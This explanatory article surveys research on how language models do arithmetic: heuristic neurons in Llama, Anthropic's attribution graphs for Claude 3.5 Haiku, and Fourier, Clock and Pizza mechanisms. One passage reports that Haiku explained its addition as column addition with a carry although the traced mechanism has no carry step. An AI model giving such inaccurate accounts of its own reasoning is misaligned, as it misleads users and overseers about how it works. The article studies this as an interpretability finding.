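| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | subtraction, result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | multiplication, multiples of 13 |
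| Digit pattern | the digits of an operand or the result fit a template | addition, result with tens digit 6 |
| Identical operands | both operands are the same | subtraction, raises 0 |
| Several results | the result is one of two to four values | division, results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

A program then compared each of the 3,200 neurons with each possible rule. For a rule that covers $k$ problems, it took the $k$ problems on which the neuron was most active and computed

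$$\text{score} = \frac{|P_{\text{rule}} \cap P_{\text{neuron}}|}{k}$$

that is, the share of the rule's problems that also appear among the neuron's top $k$. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplied the neuron's activity on each problem by the logit that its output weights give to the right answer, so a neuron had to favour the right numbers as well as respond to the right problems. The neuron counted as an instance of the rule if the score was at least 0.6, and it could match several rules. The program found at least one match for 91% of the neurons.

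The researchers chose the 0.6 threshold by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand. The threshold is stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones, because a neuron with random activity would score about 0.1 on "the second operand ends in 8", which covers a tenth of the problems, but about 0.5 on "the first operand is even", which covers half. The program also tried many rules, including 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each operand and for the result. Some of the matches within the 91% are therefore probably weak.

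The types are also limited to patterns that people can recognise in a plot, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. The remaining 9% of neurons showed no clear pattern, but they may still follow one that nobody has defined. Some of the neurons that matched "multiples of 13" may instead be responding to something else that overlaps with it.

### What differs between the four operations

Llama 3 8B needs six attention heads for addition, subtraction and division, but 20 for multiplication. Even with 20 heads, the multiplication circuit reaches a faithfulness of only 0.90, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the others. Multiplication is also the operation the model gets wrong most often.

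The neurons also differ between operations. Only division has neurons for several unrelated results, and the effect of a neuron for identical operands depends on the operation (in subtraction it favours 0). Nikankin and colleagues treat the four operations as four circuits because, they say, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. That figure considerably understates how much the operations have in common. The paper measures overlap by dividing the number of neurons two operations share by the total number in either set, and the result averages 54%. With 3,200 neurons in each set, this means two operations share about 2,240 neurons on average, or 70% of each set.

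### Switching the rules off

A neuron could match a rule without the model relying on it, so the researchers ran two ablation tests. In one, they switched off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. For each heuristic, they took 100 solved problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not. For the rule "the first operand is even", 226−68 belongs to the first group.

Without these neurons, accuracy on the problems their rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95% to 66%. It generally fell less on other problems, so the model relies on these neurons mainly where their rules apply. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the model still solved most of the covered problems. Some neurons don't respond to every problem their rule covers, so removing them has no effect on those problems, and each problem also falls under several other rules that still contribute to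 the right answer.

In the other test, they started from a single problem, such as 226−68. They listed the heuristics that should apply, given the operands and the answer 158, and switched off the neurons that best matched them. As a comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that did not apply. Switching off the matching neurons reduced accuracy much more in all four models, most clearly in the two Llama models. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

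This second test is good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter, because the researchers could predict from the problem alone which neurons the model would need. It is weaker evidence that the neurons work independently, because removing the ones that apply to 226−68 would also make the answer wrong if they were parts of one coordinated procedure.

### Why some answers are wrong

Llama 3 8B gets about one in six of the multiplications wrong. A bag of heuristics could fail because too few rules apply to a problem, or because enough rules apply but contribute too weakly to the correct answer. To find out which, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong.

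On average, more heuristic neurons matched the problems that the model got wrong than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. The researchers then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the right answer, taking into account how active each neuron was. This total was slightly lower for the problems that the model got wrong. The researchers concluded that the model fails mainly because its rules promote the right answer too weakly.

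The evidence for this is weak. The sample is small, the difference is slight, and the total leaves out how much the same neurons raise the wrong answer the model chose. If one group of rules raised the correct answer, 158, by 15 and another raised 168 by 16, the total for 158 would still look normal.

### The rules during training

The bag of heuristics might have replaced an earlier method during training. Testing this requires copies of a model saved at different stages, which EleutherAI has published for Pythia 6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues examined the final version, after 143,000 training steps, and earlier ones at intervals of 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest at which they found good performance on arithmetic.

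The share of the final model's heuristic neurons that already had the same rule rose gradually from the earliest version of the model onwards. Each version also had heuristic neurons that would later lose their role, but on average across versions, the neurons that lasted until the end accounted for 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution.

The researchers then repeated the test of removing the neurons that match a problem. Removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training. If the model had first relied on some other method, this should have done little harm in the early versions. On the study's project page, Nikankin and colleagues call a separate mechanism based on an algorithm unlikely.

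That conclusion holds only for Pythia from step 23,000 onwards. The model may have used a different method before then, perhaps for very small numbers. Pythia is also poor at arithmetic, scoring only 30% on addition and 4% on subtraction when fully trained. It is unknown whether a strong model such as Llama 3 70B acquires its rules in the same gradual way.

### Neither an algorithm nor a table

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", yet they describe the neurons as memorised heuristics. In the first statement, memorization means storing whole problems with their answers, and the model does not appear to have an entry that pairs 226−68 with 158. Each neuron covers many problems, thousands in the case of neuron 12439, and a problem can match a neuron's pattern without having appeared in the training text.

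The second statement is about individual neurons. It follows earlier work by Mor Geva and colleagues, who described the neurons of a feed-forward block as a memory in which the input weights act as a key that responds to a certain pattern and the output weights hold the response. In this sense the model has memorised the link between "a result from 150 to 180" and the tokens 150 to 180, although whether a store of rules counts as memorisation is partly a question of definition.

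"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the model has no algorithm because no single rule determines the answer, and the rules that apply to a problem aren't guaranteed to single out the right number together. Column subtraction would get every subtraction right, whereas the rules get 84% of multiplications right, and the failures are spread over problems the model could solve if the rules raised the correct answer's score a little more. This is a fair description of the evidence, but it depends on the analysis having found all the relevant structure. A procedure that used the same neurons in a way the five types of rule can't express would also look like a collection of separate rules.

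### The same neurons in symbols, word problems and code

All of these results come from bare problems such as "226−68=". In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested whether the same neurons also work when the problem is a short story or a line of Python code. They used Llama 3 8B and two smaller related models, with three billion and one billion parameters. Accuracy depended heavily on the format. On the same 2,520 multiplications, the 8B model solved 75% in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems, while the one-billion model solved 21%, 73% and 48%.

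For each operation and format, the researchers ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards by the effect of patching them. They estimated the effects with a quick approximation, then measured them exactly for the 2,000 neurons in each layer with the highest estimates. To compare the top neurons of the three formats, they divided the number that appear in all three lists by the number that appear in at least one. This overlap was greatest when the lists contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank when they were longer. The most important neurons therefore tend to be shared by all three formats, while less important ones are more often specific to one.

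The researchers tested whether the model needs the shared neurons. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages quickly destroyed the signal for the right answer, while doing the same to equally many random neurons had little effect. They then kept only the shared neurons and averaged out all the others in the late layers. For addition and subtraction, this recovered nearly all of the signal when they drew the shared neurons from lists of about 100 to 500 per layer. Multiplication and division required longer lists. Both tests left the attention heads and the early layers untouched, so the shared neurons are sufficient only when those parts work normally.

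One experiment tested problems that a model solves in one format but not in another. For example, a model might give 158 for the Python version of 226−68 but a wrong answer for "226−68=". The researchers recorded the activity of the shared neurons at the last position in the Python run and copied it into the failed run. Copying the activity of the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% of failures when the activity came from word problems, but was less reliable when the activity came from code. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

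Naganna and colleagues conclude that a model fails in one format mostly because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, rather than because it uses a different circuit. The comparison with random neurons shows that the effect is specific to the shared ones. However, the copied activity comes from a run that had already reached 158, and these neurons write the answer, so copying their activity may transfer the finished answer. That would still show that the three formats use the same neurons to write results, but it would not explain why the failed run went wrong. The cause could lie earlier, for example in heads that delivered poor information about 226. The researchers also describe a control that could help, copying activity from a problem with different operands, but their discussion of the results compares the matching activity only with that of random neurons.

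They then applied the five-type classification to the shared neurons in each format. In the eight-billion-parameter model, 594 of the 784 neurons shared for addition (76%) matched at least one rule, compared with 91% in the original study. For division, only 424 of 768 did. In addition, rules about the digits of the result were the most common, followed by rules about its remainder and its range. Neurons often had several labels, and on average only 30.6% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same set in all three formats (53.9% for addition). The sets overlapped far more than chance would predict, so a neuron's role is broadly similar across formats, though for most neurons it isn't identical.

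### What both studies leave out

Both studies chose neurons using only problems the model had solved, so their lists could omit neurons that matter mainly when the model answers incorrectly. They also looked for heuristics mainly at the last position and in the late layers, but partial rules may operate elsewhere too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) split the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B into many small units and found a family of them that pick out operands by several unrelated heuristics, much like the neurons.

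Every model in the two studies reads numbers up to about 500 or 1,000 as single tokens, so it has to produce an answer such as 158 in one step instead of digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people's methods depend on splitting numbers into digits, so a model that reads single digits might work differently.

Another study of Llama 3.1 8B raises doubts about whether the rules are unrelated. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) located the part of the model's state that carries the sum, then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to it. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching these off cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The model uses the same neurons for questions such as "what month is six months after August?", where it computes 6+8=14 and then converts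 14 to February.

The neurons on such a list depend partly on the method. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by an estimate of their effect that takes less computation, and the top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition.

Many of the 28 neurons resemble remainder rules, with activity that repeats each time the sum increases by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Two of them respond to whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just those two, the model shifted towards neighbouring answers that were odd instead of even, or the reverse. Neurons with the same period also work as a group. For example, no single neuron with a period of five gives the remainder after division by five, but their combined output does. This grouping fits a rival account, in which models add by rotating numbers around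 circles. The program that sorted neurons into heuristics could not have detected the grouping, because it scored each neuron separately.

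## Claude 3.5 Haiku: a rough sum and an exact last digit, worked out in parallel

Nikankin and colleagues scored each Llama neuron separately, which didn't show how the rules feed into one another. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers that trace such connections for individual prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Both papers examine the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The "calc:" prefix is there because a smaller 18-layer research model, which *Circuit Tracing* also studies, adds much better with it, though Haiku doesn't need it.

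### A second network that stands in for the neurons

Since single neurons often mix unrelated roles, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the model's feed-forward blocks write. Its units are the features, and their activity in layer $\ell$ is

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the model's state at that layer, $W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}$ holds the weights that fix what each feature responds to, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. An active feature can write to the feed-forward output of its own layer and of every later one, hence "cross-layer". The training penalty has two parts, one for reproducing the original output badly and one for having many features active at once. The second part favours features that each respond to one recognisable thing.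 The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active on each token.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features led to one particular answer. Its nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The weights of all the arrows into $t$ add up to the total input that $t$ receives. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten and costs about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group together, by hand, features that do much the same job.

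Much of the model remains unexplained. The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and each graph includes error nodes to make up the difference. These nodes feed into features, but nobody can interpret them or trace their origins. The researchers also take the attention patterns from the original run as given, so a graph can show that a head brought 59 to the "=" sign but not why it read from that position. When they replaced the 18-layer model's feed-forward blocks with the transcoder and made no corrections, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of a set of test prompts.

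Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Addition suits this method unusually well because researchers can check every feature against every possible two-digit problem.

### A grid of 10,000 sums

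Researchers usually label a feature by reading text on which it is active, and the labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 tended to come next when it was active, but it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

They found the mistake because they could test addition exhaustively. They ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activity at the "=" sign. They plotted each feature's results on a grid with a on one axis and b on the other, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. For two-digit addition, this operand plot is a complete record of when the feature is active.

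The shape of the plot shows what the feature responds to. A feature that responds only to the rough size of one number gives a band parallel to an axis. A feature for sums of about 92 gives a diagonal stripe, since 40+52 and 52+40 both lie on it. The feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a grid of isolated points spaced ten apart. Ten numbers from 0 to 99 end in 6 and ten end in 9, so it covers 100 sums in which the number ending in 6 comes first.

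### From 36 and 59 to 95

At the positions of the two numbers, early features separately represent each number's last digit, its exact value and its rough size. Attention heads bring this information to the "=" sign, where several chains of features process it at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues describe two of them in detail:

| Stage | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| One number | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
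| Both numbers | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Sum | about 92 | ends in 5 |

Features in the rough path respond to ranges of numbers with fuzzy edges, and their labels are approximate, so a feature for numbers "near 57" can respond to 59. Ameisen and colleagues divide this path into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision path, whose features respond to narrower ranges. Together, the two give a fairly close but seldom exact estimate of the sum.

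The rough estimate and the last digit then combine in features for sums that end in 95, which among two-digit problems would be 95 or 195. Earlier features also act directly on the output. The rough features raise the logits of numbers in their range, and the feature for 6 plus 9 raises the logits of numbers ending in 5, so both raise the logit of 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers, and Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program".

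To see whether the model treats sums the same way beyond the single sum in a graph, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the connections between all features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, using only the weights that don't depend on the prompt. Most of these connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the feature for 6 plus 9 and from one for 7 plus 8. They suggest replacing Nikankin and colleagues' "bag" of heuristics with a "graph" of heuristics, since simple rules about the inputs feed into more specific rules about the sum.

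### Why two partial answers are enough

Suppose the rough path narrows the sum to ten consecutive whole numbers, such as 88 to 97. Ten consecutive numbers all have different last digits, so only 95 ends in 5.

This division of labour saves a great deal of storage. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a table of 10×10 digit pairs covers every case. The rough path needs some precision, though. If it registered only that one number was in the thirties and the other in the fifties, the sum could lie anywhere from 30+50=80 to 39+59=98, and both 85 and 95 would remain. In general, if each number is known to within a band of $w$ consecutive values, the sum can take

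$$2w - 1$$

different values. To leave a single number with the right last digit, this must be at most 10, so bands of five values are narrow enough. With 36 in the band 35–39 and 59 in the band 55–59, the sum lies between 90 and 98, and only 95 ends in 5.

There are 20 such bands between 0 and 99, which makes 400 pairs of bands. Together with the 100 digit pairs, that gives 500 entries, which could replace a table of 10,000 sums. This count is for an idealised scheme, whereas Haiku's bands are blurred and overlap, and its features duplicate one another. The researchers list 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit addition in the 18-layer model.

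The rough path also replaces the carry. The last-digit path supplies only the 5, and choosing between 85 and 95 is the same as deciding whether to carry a 1. The rough path can make that choice because it represents 36 and 59 more precisely than by their tens digits alone.

Partial rules of this kind can be very reliable. Haiku answered all of the two-digit prompts correctly, and the 18-layer model, which has similar but less precise features, got 98.6% right. Haiku's split between a rough size and an exact ending resembles the distinction Dehaene and colleagues drew between approximate and exact arithmetic in people. The resemblance is not evidence that brains and Haiku add in the same way.

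### Why a unit can't detect the sum in one step

Ameisen and colleagues give a short proof to explain why the model needs features for pairs of digits, instead of going straight from the two numbers to "the sum ends in 5". The proof is about units that add up their inputs and switch on above a threshold, as both ordinary neurons and transcoder features do.

Take a unit that reads two numbers $x$ and $y$. Its input is

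$$h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c$$

where $p(x)$ is the contribution of the first number, $q(y)$ that of the second, and $c$ a constant. Now suppose the unit is meant to detect that the sum equals 5, so it has to switch on for 1+4 and for 2+3. Adding the two inputs gives

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) + 2c = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one term on the right must be too, so the unit also switches on for 1+3, which is 4, or for 2+4, which is 6. This is true for any $p$ and $q$, however the model represents the numbers.

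A unit can, however, detect one pair of endings. If a first number ending in 6 contributes 1, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1, everything else contributes 0, and the threshold is 1.5, the unit switches on only when both conditions hold. In the next step, another unit can add up the outputs of the units for all pairs whose sum ends in 5, such as 6 and 9, 7 and 8, or 2 and 3, and switch on if any of them is active. Detecting the last digit of the sum therefore takes two steps.

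The proof doesn't cover every model. Llama 3's neurons multiply two weighted sums, and the product can be made positive only within a narrow range of results, so a neuron could in principle detect "the sum equals 5" in a single step. The transcoder's features can't do this, so a graph drawn with them has to contain some intermediate step even if the model itself doesn't use one.

Ameisen and colleagues call the units for pairs of endings "lookup table" features. Each one stores only the last digit of an answer, not the whole answer. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active for sums of numbers with those endings, from 6+9=15 to 96+99=195, and contributes only that the answer ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to the way people memorise the addition table for one-digit numbers. A table like this is one step of a calculation. The pamphlet in Levesque's Summation Room also contained a 10×10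 table of digits, and he held that the person who used it was adding.

### Suppressing one digit at a time

The graphs describe the transcoder's version of the model, so the researchers checked them by changing features in the model itself. They took one group of features at a time, replaced each feature's activity with its negative, and recorded the later features and the answer. This is a stronger change than setting the features to zero, which they found often had too little effect on the answer, probably because the features capture each mechanism only in part.

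Suppressing the last-digit features of either number silenced the whole last-digit path, including the feature for 6 plus 9 and those for sums ending in 95. The feature for "about 92" was mostly unaffected. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number silenced the rough path but left the last-digit path active. This is what one would expect if the two paths work separately and meet only near the end.

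The answers themselves are harder to explain:

| Suppressed features | Result |
|---|---|
| 36 ends in 6 | 98 |
| 59 ends in 9 | 91 |
| Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | answers spread over a range of 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | answers spread over a wider range |

With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently gave 98, which has the last digit of 9+9=18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should leave 6+6=12 and lead to 92, but the model gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt". Both wrong answers are still in the nineties, which supports the claim that one path sets the last digit and another sets the size. The results don't show how the model produces the last digit when one of its inputs is missing. The negative values used for suppression may also disrupt the model, as ablation to zero can.

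The third row gives some idea of how precise the rough path is. Without the 6-plus-9 feature, the model's answers spread over about five numbers, when a range of ten would be enough. But 98 is six away from 92, so the rough path is better thought of as favouring numbers near 92 than as setting a sharp boundary.

Some of the agreement between graphs and experiments comes from the method. Lindsey and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed and held the feed-forward outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the direct effect of one feature on the next was almost certain to match the graph. They also usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. The changes in the final answer are much better evidence because the set-up doesn't guarantee them, and the researchers consider them the most important check.

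### The same feature in a list of references

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that contains no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model was predicting the minute at which a measurement period would end. The period had begun at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted minute 45. The feature was also active in a business table where costs rose by about $8,970 per row and the entry after $26,880 was $35,820. It was apparently active there because 26 thousand and about 9 thousand make 35 thousand.

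Academic references also activated it. One passage cites the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, and the year comes next. The journal was founded in 1960 with volume 1, so volume 36 came out in 1959+36=1995. The graph for this prediction contained five features recognisable from the plain sums. They combined with two groups of features for the founding year, one representing its rough date (about 1960) and the other its last digit, 0. The model apparently also represents what it has learned about *Polymer* as a rough value and an exact last digit.

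The researchers then suppressed the 6-plus-9 feature. This had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but its indirect effect, through the features for the sum, was strong enough to change the prediction. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9+9 ends in 8. This is a better test than suppressing the 6 in 36+59, because the researchers could say in advance which digit should appear.

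The experiment also suggests that the model didn't produce the year from memory alone. References to *Polymer* are common, so the model could have stored the fact that volume 36 appeared in 1995. But exchanging one addition feature for another changed the answer to 1998, which would be unlikely if the model had only recalled that fact. The experiment concerns a single citation, so it can't show how often the model adds and how often it recalls. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

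Sometimes the sum is only an intermediate result. Given the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continues with 27. In the graph, the features for 4+5 raise the logit of 9, but together with features that respond to the form of the expression, they also activate later features that use 9 as a step towards 27. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign of a general strategy, in which the model reuses the same small tables for many calculations and the context determines what happens to the result.

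### The model describes carrying

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the answer to 36+59 in one word and, after it replied 95, asked it to explain briefly how it got that. The model described ordinary column addition, including the carried 1. Their attribution graph for the 95 in this longer conversation contained the same features as before, on both the rough path and the last-digit path.

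The researchers attribute this to the model learning the two abilities in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe the method they were taught at school. It learned to do sums by being adjusted until its answers came out right, and nothing in that process ties its method to its explanation. The model's description is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and part of it matches the graph, since the model does have a stored link between 6 plus 9 and a final 5. However, the graph has no step that corresponds to carrying the 1.

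Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), its summary for general readers, that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies. The experiment supports the more modest claim that the model's description doesn't match the mechanism found in the graph. The dispute over fast counting raises a similar doubt about people's reports of their own arithmetic. When a language model fluently explains that it carried a digit, the explanation isn't evidence that it did.

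### Replications and later work

Anthropic's two papers study one commercial model and one small research model, and outsiders can't access the internal states of either. Anthropic has released tools that draw attribution graphs for open-weight models so that others can use the method. The first studies it announced with these tools examined multi-step reasoning and multilingual behavior in small Gemma and Llama models, not addition.

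The closest match outside Anthropic is a study of how OpenAI's small GPT-2 model compares numbers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained cross-layer transcoders on the model and tested them on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. The features again looked like partial rules. One was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it made larger numbers more likely and smaller ones less likely. Another favoured larger numbers whatever the input. A third favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire's results differed somewhat from an earlier analysis of the same task, mainly because some of the features responded to such narrow sets of inputs. Training transcoders encourages narrow features, so some of that narrowness may come from the tool.

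*ADAG* (2026) presents a system that automatically sorts the features in an attribution graph into clusters and labels each cluster, for example as "first operand X4" or "correct two digit sums". In one addition example, 42 remained the most likely answer when any one of at least 15 clusters was set to zero, with a probability between 70% and 96%. When many features support the same answer, removing one group can't show whether it contributes a little or nothing.

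It is also unclear how different Llama's neurons and Claude's features really are. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers, features that closely match a single neuron accounted for at least about half of all feature activity. These features also reappeared much more reliably than the others when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in individual neurons may therefore overlap with those Anthropic found in features more than the difference in method suggests, at least in the later layers. Such matches are much rarer in early layers.

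Transcoders also detect specific combinations that neurons miss. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on its target phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never were. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is a similar combination, so a transcoder may tend to find such pairs whether or not the model treats each pair separately.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode raise the same concern about addition in a joint review of this research. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a spiral and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs don't seem to recover that structure and instead show lookup features for many separate combinations of inputs. The reviewers suspect that transcoders "shatter" the geometry because they are trained to preserve information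 but not its shape. The swap from 1995 to 1998 fits both accounts, since replacing one pair of endings with another could select a different entry in a small table or move the model's state to a different point on a circle.

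## GPT-J: numbers on a helix, addition as rotation

The best evidence that a language model adds with a single algorithm comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). The paper mainly studies GPT-J, the model that Razeghi and colleagues had tested on frequent and rare numbers. According to the paper, GPT-J represents each number as a point on a helix and adds two numbers by rotation. The idea comes from research on much smaller networks trained to add hours on clocks with 59 or 113 hours.

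### The last digit as an angle

On a dial with the ten digits spaced evenly around it, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. Counting to 36 takes the pointer around three times and leaves it at 216 degrees, on the 6. Counting to 59 leaves it at 324 degrees, on the 9. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which puts the pointer on the 5, the last digit of 95. There is nothing to carry, because a full turn brings the pointer back to where it started.

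A network can store an angle as the horizontal and vertical position of the pointer, which are its cosine and sine. To add two angles $x$ and $y$ stored in this way, it needs two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

The cosines of 216 and 324 degrees are −0.81 and 0.81, and both sines are −0.59. The first line then gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, and the second gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. These are the pointer's coordinates at 180 degrees.

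Each line multiplies a value computed from one number by a value computed from the other. Ordinary neurons such as GPT-J's, unlike Llama's, cannot directly multiply two inputs, so a network that uses them to rotate numbers must compute those products indirectly.

### Clocks and pizzas in small networks

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. This delayed jump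 is called "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does. It places each number $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, on five separate dials with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its attention heads and neurons combine the sines and cosines of the two numbers as in the identities above. The score of each possible answer $c$ is then approximately a weighted sum over the five dials:

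$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right remainder, so the right answer gets the highest score.

A single dial can't reliably separate the right answer from wrong ones. On the dial with $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 is only about 3 degrees from the right one and scores 0.998 instead of 1. On the dial with $k=35$, the same wrong answer is 172 degrees away and scores −0.99. Adding the scores from all the dials gives the right answer a clearly higher total than any other.

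Several tests support this account. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it. During training, the rotation developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy jumped when a training penalty on large weights had removed those answers.

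Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock algorithm and found that a slightly different network uses another one. That network's attention was fixed, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. It still placed the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4. Both pairs add to 6, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9. The network only has to detect which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices, which is why the method is called the Pizza algorithm.

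Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple neurons can easily compute. Its weakness is numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The score for Pizza reflects this:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The first factor in the Pizza score, which the Clock score lacks, falls to zero when the numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On each of the network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

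The network gets around the weakness by using the method on several circles at once, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. Networks trained with other settings used methods without any circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) is one later attempt to find a single description of all these variants.

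Finding circles in a language model isn't enough to show how it adds numbers, because both the Clock and the Pizza start from circles.

### Slow and fast waves in GPT-2 XL

Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so it was not obvious that a language model would use circles for them. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found evidence of circles in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, the model correctly answered 99.74% of held-out sums.

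For a problem such as 15+93, they recorded how much each layer raised or lowered the logit of every number and split the result into regular waves along the number line. A wave with a period of 2 raises the logits of either all the even or all the odd numbers, while a very long wave raises those of numbers in one broad region, such as those near the answer, 108. Among the short waves, only those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were strong. Researchers call these waves Fourier features.

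The researchers then filtered out waves to see how the model's answers changed. Removing the long waves from the feed-forward blocks cut accuracy to 35.9%, and the wrong answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention layers cut it to 78.4%, and the errors were smaller than 6. Removing the long waves from attention or the short ones from the feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by less than two points each. GPT-2 XL thus separates the approximate size of the answer from its exact ending, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

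The periodic features come from the original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums from scratch, it reached only 94.44% accuracy and showed no short waves. Its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, reached 53.95% from scratch, but it got every test sum right when it used fixed number representations taken from a model trained on text.

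*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, in older word-representation methods, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Models may therefore learn to store numbers in waves partly because of how people use numbers, for example their preference for round ones.

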